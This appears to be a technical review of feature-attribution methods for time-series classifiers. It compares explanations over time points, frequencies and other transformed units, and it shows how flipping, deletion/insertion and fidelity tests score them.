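# Comparing explanations in different units: feature flipping and fidelity tests for time points and frequencies

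## Attribution, units and transforms

Feature attribution methods explain single outputs of a machine-learning model. Here, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the samples of a sound recording or the readings of a heart monitor, and returns one or more numbers, usually a probability for each class. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of a given input contributed to the output.

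The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions, one per feature. It distinguishes attribution from interpretability, which is a property of the model, and from explanation in general, which also covers counterfactuals, rules and examples. An attribution is also not a causal effect. Reading it as what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature requires assumptions about where the data came from, which people rarely state.

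A unit is the part of the input that receives one score. In a photograph it is usually a pixel. In a time series it is by default a single time point, because most models take time points as input. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* that a single time point often means nothing to a person. Their example is a model that classifies a single sinusoid by its frequency.

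### A classifier for two sinusoids

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a model of this kind by hand, so its workings are known. Its inputs are cosine waves with frequencies clustered around 1 Hz (one cycle per second) in class one and around 4 Hz in class two. The network has two parallel filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passing those above. After each filter, the network sets negative values to zero and averages the result over time. Each wave gets through only the filter for its class, so the larger average gives the class. If a filter multiplies a wave of amplitude *a* by *b*, the average is *ab*/π.

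Kechris and colleagues explained this network with integrated gradients, which scores each unit by multiplying its value by the model's average sensitivity to it along the path from an all-zero input to the real one. When the units were time points, high scores appeared at regular intervals, and they found it unclear how those points contributed to the model's output.

The formula behind the stripes is short. Suppose the input lasts two seconds at 100 samples per second, so that it has *N* = 200 points, and suppose the filters are perfect. For a 1 Hz wave of amplitude 1 the low channel gives 1/π, about 0.318. The score of time point *n* comes out as

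$$A_n=\frac{1}{N}\cos\theta_n\left(\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\cos\theta_n\right),$$

where θₙ is the position of the wave in its cycle at that point. The score peaks at every crest, once a second, and vanishes where the wave crosses zero. For a 4 Hz wave in the high channel the score is close to |cos θₙ|/2*N*, which peaks at crests and troughs alike, eight times a second.

These scores are correct and add up to the model's output, as they should. But no crest matters more than any other, and the model responds to the spacing between crests, which is not a property of any single point. *FreqLens* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, similarly argues that time-level methods in general cannot directly identify periodic patterns.

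### From time points to frequencies

A transform, in the sense that matters here, is an invertible rewriting of a signal in other units. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) turns *N* time points *x*ₙ into coefficients *y*ₖ, one for each wave that fits a whole number *k* of cycles into the window:

$$y_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{x_n}{\sqrt N}\left(\cos\varphi_{kn}-i\sin\varphi_{kn}\right),\qquad \varphi_{kn}=2\pi kn/N.$$

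The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes each coefficient *y*ₖ by multiplying the signal point by point with a wave of *k* cycles and adding up the products. The sum is large if the signal contains that wave and zero if it does not. Each *y*ₖ is a complex number that holds the wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (where in its cycle it starts). The inverse DFT adds the waves back together and returns the original points without loss.

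For a real-valued signal, half of the coefficients mirror the other half, so a signal of *d* points has 1 + *d*/2 distinct coefficients, rounded down. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) give this count for their frequency explanations in *timeXplain*. The two-second signal has 101, at 0 Hz (the signal's mean), 0.5 Hz, 1 Hz and so on up to 50 Hz. Describing the signal still takes 200 numbers, since nearly every frequency needs both an amplitude and a phase. If the amplitude and phase share one score, the explanation scores 101 frequencies instead of 200 time points.

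When the units are frequency components, the map of the 1 Hz wave has one peak, because the 1 Hz component receives the whole 0.318 and the others receive zero. Kechris and colleagues prove this for their type of network and show that the height of the peak follows the filter's strength at that frequency.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because integrated gradients from a zero baseline multiplies each score by the unit's own value, so frequencies absent from the input score zero. A pure 1 Hz wave contains only 1 Hz, so the peak could not have appeared at any other frequency, regardless of the model.

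A harder test is to add a 1 Hz and a 4 Hz wave of equal strength and explain only the low channel. Both frequencies are now in the input, and the map still gives 0.318 to 1 Hz and nothing to 4 Hz, which is exactly what the filter does. The map over time points does worse here. Its scores become

$$A_n=\frac{1}{N}\left(\cos\theta_n+\cos4\theta_n\right)\left(\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\cos\theta_n\right),$$

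and they carry a strong 4 Hz ripple from a wave that the channel ignores. Over the whole window the ripple sums to zero, but a person looking at the map sees it all the same.

Kechris and colleagues describe this mixing in pulse recordings from a wrist sensor, where every time point contains both heartbeat and interference from movement. Signals from different sources add together, whereas in a photograph one object usually hides another, so a pixel belongs to only one of them.

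The DFT has the opposite weakness. Each coefficient describes the whole window, so a frequency map cannot show when something happened. The short-time Fourier transform is a compromise: slide a window *w* along the signal and take a Fourier transform at each position. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, write it as

$$X[\tau,\omega]=\sum_n x_n\,w(n-\tau)\,e^{-i\omega n},$$

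with τ for the position of the window and ω for the frequency. The unit is now a time-frequency cell, one frequency during one stretch of time.

The window length determines how precisely the cells resolve time and frequency, and a gain in one means a loss in the other. If the two-second signal is cut into one-second windows, the frequencies lie 1 Hz apart, so the slow wave and the fast wave each have their own cell. Half-second windows locate an event more precisely in time, but the frequencies then lie 2 Hz apart. The 1 Hz wave completes only half a cycle in each window, so no cell matches its frequency and its energy leaks into the surrounding cells.

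Leakage also depends on the shape of the window. According to Vielhaben and colleagues, a window with hard edges separates neighbouring frequencies well but works poorly when a strong component and a weak one are far apart in frequency. A window with soft edges has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. So a single wave can occupy one cell or many, regardless of the model.

### Other units for the same model

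Explaining a model in different units does not require training a new one. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) gives the general method. For a model *M* that expects time points and any invertible function *F*, it defines a second model *M′*(*z*) = *M*(*F*⁻¹(*z*)). *M′* converts the transformed signal back into time points and passes them to *M*, so its predictions are those of *M*. An attribution method applied to *M′* then scores the new units. Vielhaben and colleagues do this with a virtual inspection layer attached in front of the network. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) had already described the same step for other inputs, with the Fourier representation of an image as its example.

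The choice of units is therefore wide:

- Wavelet coefficients measure how strongly a short wave-like pulse, stretched to a given scale, appears at a given moment; they are precise in time for high frequencies and precise in frequency for low ones.
- Independent components are statistically separate sources behind a recording with several channels, and Kechris and colleagues used them to ask whether a seizure detector relied on epileptic activity or on muscle noise.
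- Trend and season split a series into its slow drift and its repeating cycle, and in a forecast that Kechris and colleagues explained, the trend contributed 7.5 and the season −1.96.
- Differences between neighbouring points, one of Rezaei and Liu's proposals, turn a flat stretch into zeros.
- Image patches are squares of neighbouring pixels that share one score.

Units can also be coarse. Mujkanovic and colleagues score whole time slices and whole frequency bands, which they call fragments.

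A model's time map and frequency map need not be translations of each other, even though the signal and its DFT are. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, trained networks on artificial signals with a short distinctive shape, a dominant frequency, or both. For an input that had both, one network's time map highlighted the shape, while its frequency map highlighted the dominant frequency.

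To detect such cases, Rezaei and colleagues borrowed an uncertainty principle from signal processing. If a signal of *N* points has *N*ₜ non-zero values in time and *N*_f non-zero values in frequency, then *N*ₜ·*N*_f ≥ *N*. Separately computed time and frequency attributions can violate this bound. For example, if the scores for a 200-point input fall on 10 time points and 5 frequencies, the product is 50, so the two maps cannot show the same feature. In practice attributions are seldom exactly zero, so the researchers used a version of the bound that tolerates small remainders outside the main time points and frequencies.

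The results varied by attribution method and class. For a ResNet, a standard network design, DeepLIFT's attributions violated the bound on 76% of the two-feature inputs of one class and on none of the other's. LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, violated it on 90% or more of those inputs. But LIME did so just as often when the input contained only the short shape, so a violation doesn't prove that the model uses two features and may only mean that the attribution is noisy.

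### True to the model, useful to people

Asking which of several maps of one decision is best combines two questions, and the rest of the subject is very hard to follow unless one keeps them separate.

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. Frehr and colleagues define it in nearly these terms. Rezaei and Liu use a more practical definition, in which an explanation is faithful if the features with the highest scores have the most effect on the prediction. The difference matters because measuring that effect requires changing the features, and changing a time point is a different operation from changing a frequency.

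The other question is whether the unit suits the people who read the explanation. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue from their experience with applied projects that models are only as interpretable as their features, and that different users may need different ones. Rezaei and Liu assume that a sparser map, with fewer high scores, is easier to interpret. This is plausible for the two sinusoids, but they do not establish it, and they leave it to a practitioner who knows the data to judge whether a representation suits it. Kechris and colleagues list how to evaluate that choice as an open problem in the field, and warn that a badly chosen transform can give clean-looking maps that mislead. Perhaps no unit is good enough. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a user study in which people shown time-series classifiers preferred similar training examples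 to any overlay of scores.

An attribution can be faithful without being in units people can use, and the reverse is also possible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a closely related distinction for language models between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an interpretation is to humans. For the 1 Hz wave, the time map accounts for the output exactly, but in units nobody can use. A frequency map with its peak at 4 Hz would be easy to read but false.

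The time and frequency maps both correctly predict the effect of removing their highest-scoring unit. Setting the top time point to zero lowers the model's output by about 0.006, while removing the top frequency lowers it by 0.318, to zero. A test that measures only how fast the output falls would therefore favor the frequency map by a factor of more than fifty.

In 2023, Vielhaben and colleagues found no existing technique for comparing explanations that use different "units of interpretability", such as time points and frequencies. They set out to supply one by extending flipping tests, which remove or add units in order of score while recording the output. Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) later reported scores for different units side by side in *Time is Not Enough*. On FordA, a collection of sensor recordings, LIME had an average faithfulness of 0.218 over time-frequency units and 0.212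 over time units. Those two figures alone don't show whether the difference of 0.006 comes from the attributions or from the units.

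## Attributing a time-domain model's output to frequencies

The virtual inspection layer of Vielhaben and colleagues puts an inverse transform in front of a model trained on time points:

$$f(x)=f\left(T^{-1}(z)\right),\qquad z=T(x).$$

The layer has fixed weights and is virtual in that it leaves the prediction unchanged. One can also insert a transform and its inverse between two hidden layers to interpret their activations in other units.

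The layer works with different methods of scoring the frequencies. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients trace the output backwards through the network and then through the layer. Masking methods instead alter the frequencies and record how the output changes.

### Relevance propagation, one layer further

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and divides it up, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. At each step it splits the relevance *R*ⱼ of a neuron *j* among the neurons *i* that feed it, in proportion to their contributions *q*ᵢⱼ:

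$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}q_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

The fractions for each *j* add up to one, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. LRP has several rules for computing *q*ᵢⱼ. Under most of them, the score of a time point is *R*ₙ = *x*ₙ*c*ₙ, where *x*ₙ is the value of the signal and *c*ₙ is a coefficient for the model's dependence on that point.

To continue into frequencies, one needs the contribution of each frequency to each time point. Write the DFT coefficient *y*ₖ in terms of its amplitude *r*ₖ and phase αₖ. For a real signal the inverse DFT is then a plain sum of waves, where φₖₙ = 2π*kn*/*N* as before:

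$$x_n=\sum_k q_{kn},\qquad q_{kn}=\frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\cos(\varphi_{kn}+\alpha_k).$$

The contribution *q*ₖₙ is the height of wave *k* at point *n*. Vielhaben and colleagues note that integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero reference give the same contributions as LRP for a linear layer like this one, so the choice of LRP matters little here.

Frequency *k* supplies the fraction *q*ₖₙ/*x*ₙ of time point *n*, so it receives that fraction of *R*ₙ. Adding up over all time points gives

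$$R_k=\sum_n\frac{q_{kn}}{x_n}R_n=\frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n c_n\cos(\varphi_{kn}+\alpha_k).$$

Vielhaben and colleagues call the method DFT-LRP. Conservation carries over, because the waves add up to the signal:

$$\sum_k R_k=\sum_n c_n\sum_k q_{kn}=\sum_n c_nx_n=\sum_n R_n.$$

This sum can also be used to check the formula, and the version printed in the 2023 preprint fails this check. The preprint first gives separate scores for the real and imaginary parts of *y*ₖ, which combine to cos(φₖₙ + αₖ), but its combined formula has a minus sign in front of the phase. With a minus sign, the waves add up to the signal played backwards, so the two totals agree only by coincidence.

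The damage is easy to see on the network from the previous section, whose low channel passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz. For a 1 Hz wave its coefficients are

$$c_n=\frac1N\left(\frac12+\frac2\pi\cos\theta_n\right).$$

With the plus sign, the 1 Hz component has a relevance of 0.318 whatever the wave's starting phase α. With the minus sign, its relevance is 0.318·cos 2α, which gives the correct 0.318 for a cosine, but 0 for a wave that starts an eighth of a cycle in and −0.318 for a sine.

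The preprint also omits the factor 1/√*N*, which multiplies every score by the same number (about 14 for a signal of 200 points) and doesn't change their order. Both errors are probably only in the paper, not in the code. On test signals with random phases, DFT-LRP located the relevant frequencies exactly as well as integrated gradients computed through the layer, which would be very unlikely if the code had the wrong sign.

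### The same formula from integrated gradients

Kechris and colleagues reach the frequencies by another route, which they call cross-domain integrated gradients. Ordinary integrated gradients needs real inputs, and Fourier coefficients are complex. Their solution is to treat each coefficient *z*ₖ = *u*ₖ + *iv*ₖ as two real inputs and add the two scores. With *g*(*z*) = *f*(*T*⁻¹(*z*)) and a baseline ẑ,

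$$IG_k=\int_0^1\left[(u_k-\hat u_k)\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_k}+(v_k-\hat v_k)\frac{\partial g}{\partial v_k}\right]dt,$$

where *t* runs along the straight line from ẑ to *z*. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(x̂), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Kechris and colleagues point out that the transform also makes new baselines possible, such as the same signal with some of its components filtered out. Only those components can then receive a score.

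For the DFT, this is the formula above. The transform is linear, so a straight line between two spectra corresponds to a straight line between their signals. The model therefore receives the same intermediate inputs in both cases and has the same average gradients. If *c*ₙ is the average gradient at time point *n* and the baseline is zero, then *IG*ₖ = *R*ₖ.

Kechris and colleagues derive this equivalence with the correct plus sign, but their printed result also lacks the 1/√*N* and has an extra factor of 2. The 2 fails the equal-sum check if *k* runs over all *N* coefficients. It is correct only if one counts each mirrored pair of coefficients once, and even then not for 0 Hz or the highest frequency of an even-length signal, which have no mirror image.

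The equivalence does not hold for the complex cepstrum, one of the transforms that Kechris and colleagues use. This transform takes the logarithm of the spectrum before transforming it back. A straight line between two cepstra therefore becomes a curve between two signals, so the gradients come from different intermediate inputs and the coefficients *c*ₙ change. The scores still add up to the right total.

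### When the transform has more units than the signal

In Frehr and colleagues' notation, any linear transform *U* with a matrix *S* that undoes it (*SU* = *I*) gives the relevances

$$R^{(z)}=z\circ(S^\top c),\qquad z=Ux,$$

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The total is again *x*ᵀ*c*, whatever *U* and *S* are.

The DFT and the discrete wavelet transform with orthogonal wavelets have as many coefficients as time points and only one possible *S*. The continuous wavelet transform has many more coefficients than time points, so many different matrices undo it. Frehr and colleagues have one equation per frequency and as many unknowns as wavelet scales, and they use the pseudo-inverse, a standard choice. A different *S* would give a different map of the same model and signal, with the same total. *CENDRe* (2026), which uses inspection layers to display concepts extracted from a classifier,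 avoids this problem by using only transforms with an exact inverse.

The short-time Fourier transform has the same freedom when its windows overlap. Vielhaben and colleagues rebuild the signal by dividing by the sum of all the windows at each point, which conserves total relevance for any window that leaves no gaps. A stricter requirement is that the cells of each window add up to the relevance of the time points it covers. Only windows with hard edges and no overlap meet this requirement, and hard edges make a strong wave leak into distant frequencies.

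### One set of coefficients, two maps

Let *C*ₖ be the DFT of the coefficients *c*ₙ, and γₖ its phase. The two maps are then

$$R_n=x_nc_n,\qquad R_k=r_k\,|C_k|\cos(\alpha_k-\gamma_k).$$

The time map and the frequency map come from the same signal and the same coefficients, multiplied point by point for the time map and wave by wave for the frequency map. In linear algebra terms, they are one explanation in two bases. A basis is a set of building blocks for signals, in this case single time points or whole waves.

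This explains the maps in the previous section. The low channel's coefficients contain a constant and a 1 Hz wave, but no 4 Hz component. Adding a 4 Hz wave to the input changes every product *x*ₙ*c*ₙ, which produces the ripple in the time map. In the frequency map, the new wave is multiplied by a coefficient of zero, so its attribution is zero.

The DFT of the time map can differ from the frequency map. For the 1 Hz wave, the time scores contain components at 0, 1 and 2 Hz, while the frequency map has a single peak at 1 Hz. Two maps that share every coefficient can therefore highlight different features of an input, and a disagreement between them does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

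The frequency map also holds less information. The two-second signal has 200 coefficients *c*ₙ but only 101 frequency scores, which omit any part of the coefficients that is a quarter-cycle out of step with the signal. One can calculate the frequency map from the signal and the time map if no point in the signal is zero, but one cannot recover the time map from the signal and the frequency map.

Even so, a change of basis can reveal something that is hard to notice in the original units. Vielhaben and colleagues explained a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map suggested that the classifier relied on the sharp spike of the heartbeat, as a cardiologist might. The frequency map put much of the relevance at 0 Hz, which represents the mean of the signal, and 0 Hz was the top-scoring frequency for 44.3% of the test samples. The relevance of the mean is x̄·Σ*c*ₙ,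 where x̄ is the average value of the signal, and the time map spreads this quantity over all the points.

DFT-LRP can get the coefficients wrong where the signal is zero. It computes them by dividing *R*ₙ by *x*ₙ, and sets the result to zero where *x*ₙ is zero, although the model's coefficient there may well be non-zero. Suppose a model adds two time points and the input is (1, 0). Its coefficients are (1, 1), and a gradient method applied through the inspection layer correctly assigns the whole output of 1 to the mean. Division gives (1, 0) instead, so half of the relevance goes to the mean and half to the alternation between the two points, which the model ignores. Both attributions sum to 1, so both pass the equal-sum check.

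Zeros are common in practice. The recordings in AudioMNIST, a spoken-digit dataset that many of these papers use, are padded with zeros to 8,000 samples. Vielhaben and colleagues' heartbeats were also padded to a fixed length, so the share that went to the mean may depend on the padding.

### Masking frequencies at random

Masking methods do without the coefficients altogether. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining time series models using frequency masking*, introduced FreqRISE, which needs no access to the inside of the model. It transforms the signal, multiplies the frequencies by a random mask *m* of zeros and ones, transforms the result back and records the output. After *J* masks, each keeping a given frequency with probability *p*, the score of frequency *k* is

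$$\hat R_k=\frac{1}{pJ}\sum_{j=1}^{J}f\left(T^{-1}(m^{(j)}\circ z)\right)m^{(j)}_k.$$

This estimates the model's average output when frequency *k* is present. The scores are not shares of the output and need not add up to it. For the 1 Hz wave and the low channel, with *p* = 0.5, the 1 Hz component scores 0.318 because the output is always 0.318 when that component is present. The other 100 frequencies each score 0.159, the average output over all masks, although the signal does not contain them. The scores add up to about 16. Brüsch and colleagues found that FreqRISE, unlike LRP, rarely assigns zero relevance, and suggested cleaning up its maps afterwards.

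FreqRISE adapts RISE, an older method that masks the input directly. The researchers used RISE itself to make their time maps, in a separate experiment. The masks in that experiment remove time points rather than frequencies, so the model receives altered signals that never occurred in the frequency experiment.

The two experiments can also differ greatly in precision. Suppose each uses 3,000 masks, as Brüsch and colleagues did for their artificial signals. In the frequency map of the 1 Hz wave, the score at 1 Hz is 0.159 above the rest, with a random error of about 0.005. If RISE masks single time points instead, all the scores are near 0.16, and those at the crests exceed the average by only about 0.003, roughly the size of the random error. The frequency map would be clear and the time map mostly noise, even though the model's workings are equally simple in both cases.

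For AudioMNIST, the researchers used 20,000 masks and made each one smoother by stretching 200 random values over 4,001 frequencies, or over 8,000 time points for RISE. A mask value covers about 20 neighbouring frequencies in one map and 40 neighbouring time points in the other. The methods also scored different cells within time-frequency maps, because the researchers gave FreqRISE soft, heavily overlapping windows but, citing conservation, gave LRP and integrated gradients hard-edged windows without overlap.

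### Learning which bands to keep

A learned mask needs no sampling, but it does need the model's gradients. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, split the signal with a bank of *L* band-pass filters, each of which lets through one range of frequencies. They then look for weights *m*ₗ between 0 and 1 that keep the prediction while discarding as much of the signal as possible:

$$\min_m\; D\left(f(x),\,f\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l*x)\Big)\right)+\lambda\max\left(\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l-r,\;0\right).$$

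Here *h*ₗ∗*x* is the output of filter *l*, and *D* measures how much the prediction has changed. The second term penalises a mask only when its average weight exceeds *r*, which is typically between 0.05 and 0.15. With 20 filters and *r* = 0.1, the weights can add up to 2 without a penalty. The user's choice of *r* therefore directly affects how many bands the mask highlights.

Brüsch and colleagues mask bands rather than single frequencies because most natural signals spread their energy over a range. The DFT of a one-second recording has coefficients only at whole numbers of hertz, so a mask over coefficients cannot cleanly remove a wave at 10.5 Hz. Zeroing single coefficients can also leave artefacts in the signal. As a baseline, the researchers built FreqMask, which masks single coefficients and replaces what it removes with an average over neighbouring frequencies. The band filters reproduce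 the original signal only approximately, which the researchers accept because they intend to discard most of the signal anyway.

Unlike LRP's scores, the weights identify a small part of the signal that is enough for the prediction. If a classifier responds to either of two tones and both are present, the mask can drop one with little effect on the prediction, whereas LRP would usually divide the relevance between them. The model may therefore still use a band that has a low weight.

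Frehr and colleagues extend the learned mask to time-frequency cells and wavelet coefficients in XACT. The method adds a penalty for abrupt changes in the mask and an optional one for weights on cells with almost no energy. They tune the settings separately for each transform, choosing those that score best on an insertion test, so XACT's maps in different units also differ in their tuning.

### Combining several views

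*MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) falls between these approaches. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces neighbouring pairs of values with their scaled sum and difference, then repeats this on the sums. Each level gives a view of the signal that is coarser in time. MIX scores segments of every view with a version of integrated gradients built on overlapping windows. According to Kechris and colleagues, the underlying calculation is cross-domain integrated gradients with the Haar transform as *T*.

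Unlike the other methods, MIX next uses the explanation from the best view to refine the explanations in the other views. A greedy search then collects the most important features from all the views and maps them back onto the time axis. After the refinement, the views hold different explanations rather than one explanation expressed in several bases, but these explanations are not independent of one another.

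### Consequences for comparing maps

Suppose LRP's time and frequency maps use the same coefficients *c*ₙ, and the frequency map scores better on a flipping test. Since both maps rely on the same estimate of what the model depends on, the frequency map's advantage must come from how the units group the coefficients or from how removing a unit changes the signal. The same is true of integrated gradients, as long as the inverse transform is linear.

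With RISE and FreqRISE, one of the two experiments may also have had more noise. With learned masks, one search may have found a better solution than the other. A better score for the frequency map could then reflect the units, the quality of the estimate or both, and the score alone doesn't show which. Inspection-layer maps are therefore better for studying the effect of units, although any error in the coefficients carries over into both bases.

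## How feature flipping and fidelity tests work

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP and checked its scores with a flipping test on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Almost every pixel in these images is black or white. The researchers coded black as 1 and white as −1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turned it into its opposite. Pixel flipping then goes as follows:

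1. Run the network on the image and score every pixel for the predicted digit.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Flip the first 1% of the pixels.
4. Run the network on the altered image and record its output.
5. Flip the next 1% and record again, until the predicted digit changes.

The output for the true digit fell quickly in this order, but much more slowly when the researchers started with pixels whose scores were close to zero.

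Some of the highest-scoring pixels were blank. A 3 lacks the strokes that close the left side of an 8, and flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels turned 3s into 8s. Bach and colleagues therefore decided not to grade an attribution by whether its high scores fall on the digit.

Photographs have no such natural opposite. The researchers pointed out that a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Anyone who applies the test to photographs therefore has to choose a removal rule, which specifies what replaces a removed unit.

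### Region perturbation

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs and to regions larger than a pixel. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, … be the locations in an image, highest score first, and let *g* be the removal rule. The altered images and the final score are

$$x^{(0)}=x,\qquad x^{(k)}=g\left(x^{(k-1)},r_k\right),\qquad \text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right]\right\rangle,$$

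where *L* is the number of steps and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the output, so higher is better.

The researchers replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if arbitrary replacements lowered the output. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three photograph collections they tested, with 5,040 images from each.

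As a control, they also removed squares in random order. On one collection of photographs, SUN397, sensitivity maps (which score a pixel by the size of the model's gradient) did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suspected that these photographs were too unlike the network's training data for its gradients to be meaningful.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most widely used version of feature flipping. Its deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. Its insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order. A good attribution should make the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so a low area under the curve (AUC) is better for deletion and a high one is better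 for insertion.

For an input with *d* units, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output after removing the set of units *S*, and let *S*ₖ be the *k* units with the highest scores. Joining the points of the deletion curve with straight lines gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{deletion}}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v(S_{k-1})+v(S_k)}{2}.$$

AOPC measures the area above the same kind of curve. Over the same steps, it ranks methods in nearly the same order.

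Suppose an input has five units, A to E, which contribute 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to an output of 1. One attribution ranks them correctly and another ranks them C, A, E, B, D. The deletion curves are:

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D, E | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Order C, A, E, B, D | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 |
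| Random order, average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The insertion AUCs are 0.68, 0.54 and 0.50. Each is 1 minus the deletion AUC, so for a model that simply adds up its units, the insertion test gives no new information.

The two tests can disagree when units interact. Suppose A and B are interchangeable, and the model adds 0.70 if at least one of them is present. The order A, B, C, D, E now has a deletion AUC of 0.40, the best possible, and an insertion AUC of 0.74. The order A, C, D, E, B has the best possible insertion AUC, 0.80, because B adds nothing once A is present. But its deletion AUC is 0.76, worse than the average of 0.64 for a random order. No single ranking is best on both tests. Similarly, a learned mask that keeps only one of two redundant tones would do well at insertion and badly at deletion.

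Petsiuk and colleagues also used different removal rules for the insertion and deletion tests. They started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier might classify an oval patch of pixels on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring a small region had little effect when a good classifier could fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

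*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), like *RISE*, treats the two tests differently. It argues that deletion is the better test because it starts from the real image and examines the model near it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. This holds only for the early part of the curve, since a full deletion test also ends with a blank image. The paper links good insertion scores to spread-out maps and good deletion scores to sharp ones.

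*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports that the first few steps largely determine both scores. In its insertion test on 2,000 photographs, occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change, did worse than a random order for one network, scoring 0.154 against 0.233.

Researchers also stop the curves at different points. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most use all the pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. An AUC over the first 3.6% mainly tests the few pixels with the highest scores, so it can rank methods differently from a full curve.

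### Fixed shares and label flips

A fixed-share test uses a single point of the curve. For example, one removes the top 10% of units, or keeps only those, and compares the output with the original. In the five-unit example, removing the top two units leaves an output of 0.30 under the correct ranking and 0.45 under the other, so the correct ranking scores better.

A label-flip test instead counts the units removed before the predicted class changes, as Bach and colleagues did with digits. If the class changes when the output falls below 0.5, both rankings need two removals, so they score the same.

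Label flips, like any test that measures accuracy, have a deeper problem. An attribution explains the score of one class, but the prediction depends on the scores of all classes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that accuracy can therefore mislead even for a linear model. Suppose one unit adds 5 to both class 1 and class 2, a second adds 3 to class 1, and a third adds 1 to class 2. The model chooses class 1 by 8 to 6. Removing the first unit lowers the score of class 1 the most, but class 1 still wins by 3 to 1. Removing the second unit changes the prediction to class 2, by 6 to 5, although that unit contributes less to class 1 than the first does.

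### From pixels to time points

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, carried the idea over to attributions of single time points. They ran a fixed-share test that changes every point with a score above a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, and measures the drop in accuracy. They changed the points in four ways:

- "Zero" sets the point to zero.
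- "Inverse" subtracts its value from the maximum.
- "Swap" reverses a short stretch of the series that starts at the point.
- "Mean" replaces such a stretch with its average.

The researchers devised swap and mean for time series, where neighbouring points depend on each other and a zero may itself indicate an anomaly. As a control, they made the same changes at the same number of randomly chosen points. If an attribution is correct, changing the points it identifies should cause a larger drop than changing random ones.

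Schlegel and colleagues compared five attribution methods on ten datasets, nine from a public archive and one of heartbeats. For each dataset they trained a small convolutional network, a recurrent network (which reads the series one point at a time) and, where possible, a larger ResNet. SHAP, which estimates a unit's average effect over many combinations of other units, was the only method that beat the random control in all twelve combinations of network and change to the input. They concluded that SHAP was robust across models, while LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient maps each suited particular networks. LIME did worst, losing to the random control in all four tests on the ResNet.

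The margins between the attribution methods and the random control depended heavily on how the researchers changed the points. On the convolutional network, setting points to zero produced a drop of 0.48 for DeepLIFT and 0.17 for the control. Replacing points with their inverse produced a drop of 0.46 for the best method and 0.45 for the control. If changing random points causes almost as large a drop as changing the points an attribution selects, the test provides little evidence that the attribution found the right ones.

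On the recurrent network, DeepLIFT caused a drop of 0.00 in all four tests, although even random changes caused some drop. This looks like a failure of the test rather than of the method. The test may have changed no points. For instance, if all the scores for a series are equal, none exceeds the 90th percentile, so no points are selected for change.

The swap and mean tests may also change different amounts of data for different methods. If the stretches are five points long and ten points exceed the threshold, the test changes 50 points when the ten are far apart but only 14 when they are adjacent. Randomly chosen points tend to be scattered, so this probably made the random control harder to beat, but most methods still beat it.

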